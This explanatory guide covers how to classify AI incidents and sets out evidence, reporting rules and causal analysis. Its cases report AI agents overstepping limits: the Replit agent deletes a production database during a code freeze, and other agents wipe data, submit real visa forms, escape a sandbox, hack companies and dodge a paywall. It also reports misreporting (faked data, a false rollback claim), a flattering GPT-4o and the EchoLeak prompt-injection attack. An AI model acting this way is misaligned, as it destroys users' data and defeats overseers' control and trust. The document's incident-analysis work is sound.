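# Classifying AI incidents as system failure, use error or interaction failure

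## What the three classes mean and why the label matters

An AI incident is an event that implicates an AI system in harm, such as transcription software writing a false drug habit into a patient's record or a coding program erasing a company's data. Classifying an incident means recording what went wrong. The system may have failed, a person may have used it wrongly, or the two may have worked together badly. Investigators of air accidents and regulators of medical devices have sorted failures in similar ways for decades. The records on AI are younger and come mostly from the press. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three public collections: the AI Incident Database (AIID); the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC); and a monitor of news reports run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It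 counted 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026.

A coder, which can be a person or a program, assigns each of these events to a category. The facts of an incident often leave the coder considerable discretion over which category to choose.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who build software companies, was trying out Replit, a service where users describe an app in ordinary language and an AI agent writes the code. An agent is a system that carries out tasks by running commands as well as producing text. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) follows the story through Lemkin's posts. On 12 July he was delighted with a prototype he had built in a few hours. By 17 July he had run up $607.70 in extra charges and did not mind. On 18 July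 he complained that the agent was hiding bugs behind invented data and false reports.

Lemkin had also declared a freeze, during which nobody, including the agent, was to change anything. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025), the standing instruction was "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The agent still ran commands that deleted the production database, which held the app's live records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and violated his instructions. It also told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier saved state, was impossible, but he tried one and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised changes to the product.

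One reading of these facts is that the agent disobeyed a clear instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* reflects this reading. A classifying program listed the AI as the main cause, marked the outcome as unintentional and filed the case under "lack of capability or robustness".

The Stack instead described the incident as a chief executive having "managed to delete the production database" of his own project. Lemkin had put real records into an app that the agent was still building. He had also believed the agent about the rollback, although Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin partly conceded the point about access. In its own account, SaaStr asks "Our fault?" and answers that the team never imagined the preview and the live app would share a single database.

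That answer suggests a third reading, that the user had too little control over the agent. At the time, each Replit app used the same database for testing and live use. The freeze was only an instruction in the chat, which the platform did not enforce, and there was no mode in which a user could discuss plans without exposing the code to changes. The platform gave no one a way to stop the deletion. The false advice about the rollback also fits this reading, since the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 incidents, uses the case as an example of "insufficient control", its term for cases where users cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain an agent.

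None of these readings contradicts the facts that the others rely on. More evidence might still favour one of them, but The Stack pointed out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. The agent's confession is a poor substitute because a model wrote it after the event, in response to questioning, and the same model was wrong about the rollback.

### The classes in plain words

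Imagine a hospital program that calculates drug doses from a patient's weight.

A system failure occurs when the AI system does not do what its specification, its stated behaviour or its instructions require. For example, a dosing program is documented as converting patients' weights from pounds to kilograms, but it skips the conversion for one drug, and a patient receives more than twice the right dose. Misbehaviour by a model, such as ignoring a direct order, is also a system failure.

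The term "use error" comes from medical device safety. It means that a person who does not intend to misuse the system does something, or fails to do something, and the result differs from what the maker intended or the user expected. For example, a nurse means to type 58 but types 85, and the program calculates correctly from the wrong number.

Misuse is deliberate use of a system against its purpose or rules. For example, a clerk enters a false weight to obtain extra opioids and sells them. The keystrokes could be identical to the nurse's, but the clerk's intent makes this misuse. Overreliance, which is not misuse, means accepting or delegating more than the system's reliability warrants, as when a doctor approves two hundred calculated doses without looking at them.

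An interaction failure is a breakdown between a person and a system that neither a system fault nor a user's error explains on its own. The breakdown lies in what the person could know, see, stop or undo. Suppose the program is designed to switch to children's doses whenever a record lacks a date of birth, and to display only the final figure. A nurse enters an adult's weight correctly, sees a plausible number and confirms it, and the order cannot be recalled. The patient gets too little of the drug, even though the program met its specification and the nurse followed the training.

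Wang and colleagues define an interaction failure more broadly, as any breakdown between a person and an agent that harms people who use or encounter the agent, whether or not one side was plainly at fault. Their label for the Replit case therefore leaves open whether the agent also failed as a system.

### What follows from a label

Each class of incident calls for a different repair. After a system failure, the developer retrains the model or patches the software. After a use error, the deployer, meaning the organisation using the system, trains its staff or restricts who may operate the system. An interaction failure calls for changes to the deployment configuration, meaning the permissions, tools, approval steps and interface through which people use the model. Misuse calls for detection and sanctions, which would not prevent an honest mistake such as a nurse's typing error.

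*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that a good category should help find corrective action. In the paper's example, hidden text on a web page hijacks an agent into sending private data to a stranger. Possible repairs include filtering the agent's inputs better and blocking the agent from sites known to carry such text, but an analyst who stops at the first cause finds only one of them.

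Replit responded mostly by changing the configuration. It separated development databases from production ones, improved the rollback function, gave the agent access to the company's documentation and began work on a planning mode. Replit states in its current documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database and reads a copy to inspect live data. Had the company recorded the event only as a use error, the natural response would have been a stronger warning in the manual, and the next customer's development and production environments would still have shared a database. Had it only retrained the agent, every customer's data would still have depended on the agent following instructions.

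The repair does not prove what caused the deletion, though, because a locked database would have prevented it whether the agent had disobeyed a clear order or misread a vague one. The repair also didn't solve everything, as SaaStr doubted that a planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

### Who assigns the label, and what they stand to gain

Developers often hold the best evidence about an incident and have the most to lose if it is classified as a system failure. A deployer that bought the system has an interest in that classification, but may itself be blamed if it set the system's permissions. In one case from December 2025, the same company developed and deployed the system and employed its users.

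That month AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, went down for about 13 hours in part of mainland China. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) relays the Financial Times's account, in which Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people, but this time it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected because of a human error. Amazon said the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and "not AI". A spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* added that users have to configure which actions Kiro can take. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) notes Amazon's objection, but its machine classification still lists AI as the main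 cause.

Amazon is right that a person with the same faulty permissions could have done the same damage by hand. But Amazon did not address in its statement whether Kiro deleted anything, and "user error" was the label least damaging to the product. The company's remedy also fits that label poorly. Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access, which changes the approval steps and would make just as much sense after an interaction failure.

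Companies do not always choose the label that suits their interests. Masad could have blamed use error but did not. Still, few companies volunteer such cases. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to filings with the US securities regulator and found that the companies behind the systems had themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, which in this study include attacks on systems, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news and information people rely on. Someone who relied on these filings to learn about AI harm would therefore learn mostly about malfunctions.

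*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) explains that in regulation, the definition of an incident determines who has legal obligations and who may be liable. A broad definition gives regulators more warnings but also more paperwork, while a narrow one reduces reporting for companies but may hide a pattern.

Database editors have less money at stake, but they depend on what journalists wrote, and their credibility suffers when a label turns out wrong. The AI Incident Database (AIID) hosts several classification schemes, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. It also defines incidents broadly. In September 2026 its front page listed one incident in which a police officer had reportedly tracked a woman with a licence-plate reader and another in which a medical transcription program had invented a patient's drug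 use. Counting both as AI failures merges misuse with malfunction.

Courts are usually the last to examine an incident, and the parties are disputing who must pay. American product liability law covers defective design and inadequate warnings as well as faulty manufacture, so a maker can lose a case over a product that worked as designed. A verdict is therefore an unreliable guide to whether the system failed in the sense used for classification.

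### Event, cause and blame

What happened, what caused it and who is to blame are separate questions, but reports often answer them together. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the event with the word "deletes", then gives a cause, the agent's access to the production server. The word "unsupervised" also suggests that somebody neglected a duty.

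The OECD monitor's entry on Lemkin's case gets the first question wrong and answers the others unclearly. The AI-generated explanation in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data, and attributes the harm to "malfunction and misuse". If misuse means deliberate abuse, nothing in the published accounts supports it. At most, Lemkin can be faulted for being too trusting. He came close to agreeing when he told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he knew now, he would have challenged the agent's claim about the deletion.

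A cause, or contributing factor, is a condition that made the incident more likely or worse. An incident usually has several, so accounts that name different causes conflict only if the record allows just one. In April 2026, for example, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 erased the production database and backups of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". The founder, Jer Crane, spoke of "systemic failures", and TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* starts its explanation with the agent's access to live infrastructure.

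A person who contributed to an incident is to blame only if they had some duty, knew or could have known of the danger, and had a way to act. Lemkin's live records in a half-built app were a contributing factor, because without them the deletion would have done him little harm. Whether he deserves blame depends on what a customer should have known. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that he later warned users to be completely sure which data an agent can touch. Yet Replit was advertising to people with "0 coding skills", who could hardly be expected to ask whether preview and production shared a database. That advertising bears heavily on blame, but a coder classifying the incident can record the shared database as a cause without deciding who is to blame.

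### The order of work

In a sound classification, investigators ask these questions in a fixed order, with the system before the person. People who see a human mistake are tempted to end the inquiry there, as nearly happened with Kiro because of the label "user error".

1. Define the event. Write down the harm, who suffered it, and where the incident begins and ends. The Replit deletion and the false advice about the rollback could be one event or two.
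2. Test the system. Compare what it did with its specification, its stated behaviour and the instructions it had.
3. Test the person's act. Establish what the person did, what result they expected, and whether they meant to break a rule.
4. Test the interaction. Ask what the person could know, see, stop and undo under the deployment configuration of that day, which may have changed since.
5. Record all the causes, including those that do not fit the main category.
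6. Check agreement. Have a second coder classify the same material without seeing the first one's answer.
7. Correct the counts. Before comparing totals, allow for the incidents that never reached the record and for the interests of those who reported the rest.

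## Defining the event and collecting the evidence

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model had gone beyond its task during testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes what happened. The model had to fill out a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy would not load, so the model submitted the real form on the State Department's live site. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and reported no breach of its systems.

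Before asking what failed, a coder has to decide whether the episode is an incident, since it seems to have harmed nobody. If it is, the coder also has to decide whether to count it as one incident or 20.

### Whether a near miss counts

The main public collections define incidents differently, and Sidhu and colleagues compare their definitions. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It classifies an event that "could plausibly lead" to such harm separately, as a hazard. The AIID defines an incident as any "alleged harm or near harm event", which includes near misses. AIAAIC includes sudden events that cause or could cause harm, provided they become public.

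The visa applications would therefore be at most a hazard under the OECD's definition, while the other two collections could list them as an incident. AIAAIC could do so only because Anthropic spoke publicly about them. The word "alleged" in the AIID's definition lets editors add a case before anyone has established that the AI contributed to the harm. That is sensible for a collection built on press reports, but an entry is not proof that the AI contributed.

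A near miss, in the stricter sense, is an event that would probably have caused harm if someone or something had not intervened. The term is narrower than "hazard", which also covers a flaw that nobody has triggered. A nurse who types 85 for 58 and corrects it after a warning has had a near miss. The visa case may not qualify, because it is doubtful that the 20 incomplete forms were likely to harm anyone.

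Near misses are worth collecting because they show which safeguards work. The nurse's correction is evidence that the warning worked, and a record limited to harm would omit it. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk fields track near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. However, identifying a near miss requires guessing what would otherwise have happened, and more reports mean more work for reviewers. A coder can mark near misses in a separate field so that they don't inflate the count of harmful incidents.

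Three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, have since introduced a definition that does not depend on harm. Their joint *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits on the task or on human oversight. The visa applications appear to fit this definition, whether or not they hurt anyone. The document uses "near-miss" for an event that came close to a loss of control, even if it was not close to causing harm.

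This definition depends on what caused the event. If an agent follows hidden instructions planted by an attacker, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, and not as the primary cause of a control incident. Someone must therefore decide what caused an event before deciding whether to include it. The resulting collection would consist largely of system failures, so its totals could not show how common system failures are among AI incidents generally.

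### Where one incident ends and the next begins

An incident can have several dates. In another episode that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. The European Commission's reporting template has separate fields for the start, end and detection of an incident, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that it does not define them. The "end date" could be the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. A coder should record each date, what it marks, and whether it is known, estimated or unknown.

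The choice of boundary can also change the classification. If the Replit incident ends with the deletion, the main evidence is the agent's commands and Lemkin's instructions. If it includes the false advice about the rollback, the case also covers what Lemkin could know and undo. Treated as a separate event, the advice was arguably a near miss, because Lemkin would probably have lost the data permanently if he had believed it and given up on recovery.

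Recurring faults are harder to count. Wang and colleagues describe an authentication function, written by the coding agent Lovable, that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications shipped with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. Depending on the unit, an analyst could count one fault, more than 170 faulty applications or 18,697 exposed records.

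Sidhu and colleagues leave open how to count incidents. A workable rule is to open one record for each continuous episode in one deployment and to link records that share a fault. Separate fields record the number of actions and the number of people affected. The same fault gets a new record when it causes harm in a different deployment, or when it returns after the responsible company learned of it and had time to act. In the second case, the company's failure to fix the fault is a new contributing factor, which a merged record would hide.

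Under this rule, coders record Lovable's flaw as one incident for the app that exposed records and a linked list of hazards for the other apps with the flaw. The 20 visa applications are one event if nobody noticed the May batch before August. If Anthropic had already noticed that batch, the August applications would need a second record. Other rules are defensible, but coders have to agree on one before they start because the number of incidents depends on it.

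### Which events companies have to report

Developers decide much of what outsiders learn about an incident. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, report that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and disclosed it only when a newspaper asked.

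Reporting laws are supposed to remove some of this discretion. The definitions and EU deadlines in the table come from Sidhu and colleagues, and the status information comes from later reports by Fischer and Presta and others. A frontier model is one of the largest and most capable models.

| Rule | What a company reports | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | High-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
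| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same incidents as in California | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
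| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially the same incidents as in California | 72 hours | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |
| US federal practices | Control incidents and near-misses | None in law | Voluntary |

The EU defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition mostly excludes near misses.

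Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or education, and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, listed incident reporting among the affected duties before the amendment became law. On that reading, providers need not file reports under Article 73 until the new dates. The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 and a template in September 2025, but according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after May 2026, the final version had not yet appeared.

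California's law covers four kinds of event. Three require harm: death or injury caused by theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York's statute sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than fifty people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026).

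In the summer of 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California officials said the event did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Yet Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report at all. The breach did not obviously cause any of the listed harms, and the Commission's guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches is not binding. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic in late November.

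The visa applications prompted the first action of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Days later it put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October include one on notifying the government, but they are voluntary. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report such breakouts. The task force's demand therefore appears to rest on political pressure.

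Most of the incidents a coder meets fall outside all of these rules. The Replit deletion, for example, killed nobody, and Lemkin recovered the data. The American laws would also not cover a wrong dose from a small hospital program, because they apply only to frontier models, which New York defines by the computing power used in training. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object to this limit, noting that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026 and that researchers at the University of Toronto had shown that freely available models could power a computer worm. For now, ordinary use errors and interaction failures reach the public record mainly through the press, which affects any count of them.

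Outside coders may not have access to even a good legal report. New York opened its reporting portal in November, but according to Bot Mutiny, the state's public records law will not cover the incident reports.

### What the forms ask about cause

The Commission's template includes the questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?" The first question fits only incidents in which something went wrong with the system, so a company reporting the nurse's typing error would have to write "nothing" or misdescribe the error as a fault in the program.

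The Commission asks for so little at first because it treats reporting as a series of filings and leaves the root cause to the final one. That is reasonable when the first filing may be due within two days. But a neutral opening question, such as "What happened?", would be just as quick to answer and would not steer the later filings toward the system.

The OECD's reporting framework has 29 criteria and covers cause in more detail from the start. The reporter states whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and can choose more specific categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error. With these categories, the reporter can distinguish the clerk who deliberately entered a false weight from the nurse who mistyped a real one. The reporter can also describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system.

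"Human error" is still a very broad option that could cover both the nurse's slip and the faulty permissions in the Kiro case. Overreliance, misuse and human error also fail to describe a breakdown that neither the user nor the system explains alone. For the nurse who confirmed a child's dose for an adult because the screen displayed only a plausible final figure, a reporter would probably choose human error or overreliance, and the main label would leave out the screen's design. The OECD form does collect the system's autonomy and context of use, so a careful coder may be able to identify the design's role from those fields.

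The forms also differ in whose harm they record. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission focuses narrowly on users, while the OECD's list extends to groups such as children, businesses and trade unions. This matters for agents, which can harm people who have never used them. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore the place. A form that covered only harm to users would leave out the harm to that member.

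### The evidence each class needs

Each classification is a different claim about the incident, so each needs different evidence. To establish a system failure, a coder has to see the instructions that the system departed from. To establish a use error, the coder needs evidence of what the person expected to happen. Much of the evidence for an interaction failure is in the deployment configuration.

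| Evidence | What it helps to establish | Class it bears on most |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and the full activity log | What the person asked for and what the system did, in order | All |
| System instructions and specification | What the system should have done | System failure |
| Model version, settings and change log | Whether an update introduced the fault, and whether a rerun repeats it | System failure |
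| The user's account, training and rules | What result the person expected and whether they knew of a prohibition | Use error or misuse |
| Permissions, and who granted them | Why the system was able to do the damage | Interaction failure |
| Approval steps | Whether anyone had to confirm the action, and whether they did | Interaction failure |
| What the screen showed | What the person could have known at the time | Use error or interaction failure |
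| Time available to react | Whether the person had a real chance to stop it | Interaction failure |

Ezell and colleagues give the most detailed specification of the technical items. They divide the evidence into activity logs, system documentation and information about tools, meaning the browsers, accounts and other software that an agent operates. They also separate what belongs in a report from what a company should keep for investigators, because complete logs can contain private data. The report should name the exact model and system version, describe the tools and what they allowed the agent to do, and include a redacted log. The company should keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component with timestamps, and a log of changes to the model and the surrounding software. It should also keep a record of how the agent gained access to each tool and of the tool's state before,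 during and after the event.

Logging every component matters because a model is only part of an agent. Other code assembles the prompts, filters the outputs and passes commands to tools. If that code cuts off an error message before it reaches the model, a log of only the model's answers will make the model look at fault.

Reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting, can reveal a false assumption or a plan to break a rule. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have these traces but caution that the traces do not always reflect the reasoning that produced the action. Investigators should give a trace more weight than a confession written afterwards under questioning, such as the Replit agent's, but should use the command log to settle any conflict between the two.

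Ezell and colleagues built their list to explain the behaviour of agents, so it needs additions that cover what the user saw and knew. The logs they describe would contain the results a chatbot returned to its user, but not necessarily whether a warning was visible without scrolling or what the user had learned in training. A screenshot, a copy of the interface from the day of the incident and an early interview with the user would help. The timestamps then let an investigator work out how long the user had to react.

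That interval can affect how an incident is classified. The agent that erased PocketOS's database and backups took about nine seconds, so it would be unreasonable to record a failure to stop it as a use error. The agent's permissions also matter, and an investigator who had only the prompts would miss them. Wang and colleagues report that the agent used an access token, a kind of digital key, which someone had issued for managing web domains but which could also be used to destroy production data.

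Some of the evidence disappears quickly. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some approved business customers had agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI stored nothing by default. Anthropic took two months to discover a false police tip from its own agent, and a customer who took that long could easily find that the default copy had been deleted. The first step after an incident is therefore to ask the developer and the deployer to preserve their logs. GovAI wants the law to specify which data frontier developers must keep.

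Companies have reason to be wary of such records. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and when engineers knew, is as useful to a plaintiff as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. GovAI suggests trying safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection when they report early and frankly.

### What the public databases leave out

Coders who work from the AIID or AIAAIC will have little of this evidence. Ezell and colleagues observe that the AIID and the OECD's monitor draw on news articles and lack activity logs, system details and tool information.

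Wang and colleagues found further gaps in both the AIID and AIAAIC. The missing facts are the ones that would reveal an interaction failure. Neither database records how autonomously the agent was running, how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm, whether a person could intervene at a checkpoint, or whether anyone could undo the outcome. Neither has a field for who bore the harm.

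A coder can sometimes recover part of this from the linked news stories. Wang and colleagues read the sources for their 695 incidents and judged whether a person took part in each of the agent's contributions or the agent acted alone. They could not reliably judge how much control the person had, because reports seldom described consistently which actions needed approval or what the agent was allowed to do. As a result, an agent whose plan the user approved in advance is grouped with one whose user saw only a summary afterwards, although the first user had a chance to stop it.

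Even this rough field revealed a pattern that nobody could have seen without it. Of the 60 incidents in which people saw a problem but had no real chance to stop it, 54 involved agents with high autonomy. Wang and colleagues do not treat this as an estimate of how often such failures happen. Anyone starting a new collection should include these fields from the beginning and allow "unknown" as an answer, because a blank could mean either that there was no checkpoint or that no journalist asked about one.

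### When the cause cannot be determined

Suppose a newspaper reports that a patient received the wrong dose because a nurse "entered the wrong weight", and the hospital is the only source. The nurse may have mistyped. The program may have failed to convert pounds to kilograms, and the hospital may have misread the result. Or the screen may have displayed another patient's weight beside the right name. A coder could distinguish these possibilities with a log of what the nurse typed and what the program displayed. Without that log, a coder who records "use error" is relying solely on the hospital's account.

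"Cannot be determined" is the right label when two or more classes fit all the known facts and the evidence that would decide between them is missing. The coder should name that evidence and say who probably holds it, so that someone can request it. This requirement also stops coders from using the label simply because a case is difficult.

A coder can mark one question as undetermined and still answer the others. EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported it and Microsoft fixed it, so without evidence of actual harm it would be a hazard under the OECD's definition. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's software neither filtered out the malicious input nor blocked the harmful output.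 They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. A coder could therefore record the failed defences and mark only the model's part as undetermined. One of the schemes the AIID hosts allows for this by marking each technical cause as "known" or "potential".

Classifying an incident as an "interaction failure" requires positive evidence, such as a hidden warning or a stop button that did not work. Missing evidence does not justify choosing that class as a safe compromise when nobody knows whether to blame the system or the user. Having several known causes does not by itself make a case undetermined.

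A developer could exploit the "undetermined" label by withholding its logs, since that label does less damage to a product than "system failure". The coder should therefore record whether the company refused to provide the missing evidence, deleted it on schedule or never collected it. The coder should also date the label, because new evidence can justify reopening a case. OpenAI eventually published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach and allowed a third party to investigate it, which gave coders far more evidence than the first news stories had.

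## Deciding whether the AI system failed

After defining the event and collecting the evidence, a coder can ask whether the AI system failed. People who disagree about this often agree on what the system did but judge it by different standards.

### What the system should have done

A technical specification describes what a product does in checkable terms, such as converting pounds to kilograms for every drug. General-purpose models have no specification for most of the tasks people give them, so coders often have to rely on the developer's published account of how the model should behave. The user's instruction sets the task and sometimes its limits, as Lemkin's freeze did. A reasonable user also has unwritten expectations, for instance that an agent booking a hotel will not pay with a stranger's card.

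These standards can produce different verdicts on the same act. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists several kinds of unwanted behaviour by its Claude models, including working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic withheld the details, so the following example is invented. A user asks an agent for an industry's sales figures. The figures are on a site that charges for them, and the agent finds a way around the payment page.

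| Standard | What it requires here | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Technical specification | The browsing tool retrieves web pages | Met |
| Developer's published account | The agent respects access restrictions | Not met |
| User's instruction | The agent finds the figures | Met |
| Reasonable user's expectation | The agent does not take paid data for free | Not met |

The definition of a system failure covers every standard in the table except the reasonable user's expectation, and a coder should name the standard the system departed from. In the example, the agent departed from its developer's account. The coder should use the version of that account that applied on the day of the incident, since developers can revise their accounts afterwards.

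Sometimes the standards conflict. Ezell and colleagues describe "instruction hierarchies", in which a model gives some sources of instructions priority over others. The developer's system prompt, a set of standing instructions included in every conversation, ranks above the user's messages. If the user had told the agent to dodge the fee and the developer's rules forbade it, refusing would not have been a failure.

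A reasonable user's expectations mainly help a coder interpret an instruction, because a user who asks for sales figures won't list every unacceptable way to get them. If the system breached only an expectation, the coder should look for an interaction failure, as with the dosing program that switched to children's doses.

An AI system may have failed even if it worked as designed, because the design may conflict with what the developer told the public. Developers sometimes answer complaints by saying that the system worked as designed, but with a trained model it is often unclear what "designed" means. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI suspected that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial, had together caused the problem. Each change may have worked as designed, even though nobody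 had designed the model to flatter users.

### Inferring the cause from public reports

Repairing a system requires knowing what made it depart from the standard, and outsiders seldom know this. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) proposes a way to infer technical causes from press reports. Its Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, which the AIID uses, links three lists: what a system was for, how its makers built it, and which technical faults led to the harm.

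An annotator starts with what is easiest to know. The paper's worked example is an incident involving translation software, and the steps are roughly these:

1. Read the system's goal, "Translation", from the news reports.
2. Find earlier incidents in the database with the same goal and see which methods those systems used.
3. Infer the likely method, drawing on experts who know how such software usually works.
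4. Look up incidents that share the method, and infer the likely technical failure from them and from the experts' knowledge.
5. Link each label to the passages that support it, explain the reasoning, and mark the label "known" or "potential".

"Known" means the annotator is nearly certain, and "potential" means the annotator has above-average confidence. Neither label means the developer has confirmed anything.

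Pittaras and McGregor first tried the method on 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. Each incident received an average of 1.2 goals, 2.4 methods and 3.8 failure causes, and about 49% of all labels were "known". The annotators probably knew the cause less often than that, because the 49% includes goals, which are nearly always clear from the reports. If every goal label was "known", only about 39% of the method and failure cause labels were "known".

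Using earlier incidents as a guide is sensible when reports contain little technical detail, but it can spread mistakes. If annotators wrongly blame biased training data in one translation case, the next annotator will find a precedent for doing the same. The labels are also coarse. Ezell and colleagues mention a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities, which the AIID attributed to "distributional bias". That label doesn't show whether, for example, the developer had given poor instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers during training.

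The taxonomy lists only technical causes of failure. An annotator who applied it to the nurse's typing error would look for a fault in a program that had calculated correctly. Annotators should therefore establish that the system departed from a standard before using the taxonomy to explain why.

### Tracing an agent's behaviour

Ezell and colleagues designed their method for investigators who can obtain an agent's logs. It divides the causes of an incident into three groups:

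- System factors come from the agent's development and stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular job. The task may be unclear, a tool may be unavailable or too powerful, or a web page may contain false information.
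- Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled the job. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

Ezell and colleagues divide cognitive errors further, using the example of an agent that adds card payments to a website. The agent makes an error of observation if it overlooks existing code, and an error of understanding if it misses that a subscription requires repeated billing. It makes an error of decision-making if it builds its own card form when a safer ready-made one is available, and an error of execution if it leaves out the code that handles errors.

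EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, involved all three groups. The failed filters were a system factor, while the attacker's email and the assistant's access to confidential files were part of the context. If the model mistook the hidden commands for the user's own, the cognitive error was one of understanding, and developers would have to train the model to distinguish its user's commands from a stranger's. If it recognised the commands as malicious and complied anyway, the error was one of decision-making, and developers would have to train it to refuse.

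The groups overlap, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a reward function, the formula that scores an agent's behaviour in training, is part of the system but also expresses the goal of a task. They advise filing each factor in the group where it best helps to find a fix. That works for a single investigation, but two coders could file the same factor differently, so a project that counts causes needs a fixed rule.

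### The model or its configuration

A system can fail even when its model follows its instructions. According to a company statement quoted by Ezell and colleagues, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok in May 2025 directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The model may have been following its system prompt, but people who had asked about something else did not get a proper answer. This was a system failure caused by the prompt, and the obvious repair was to change the prompt.

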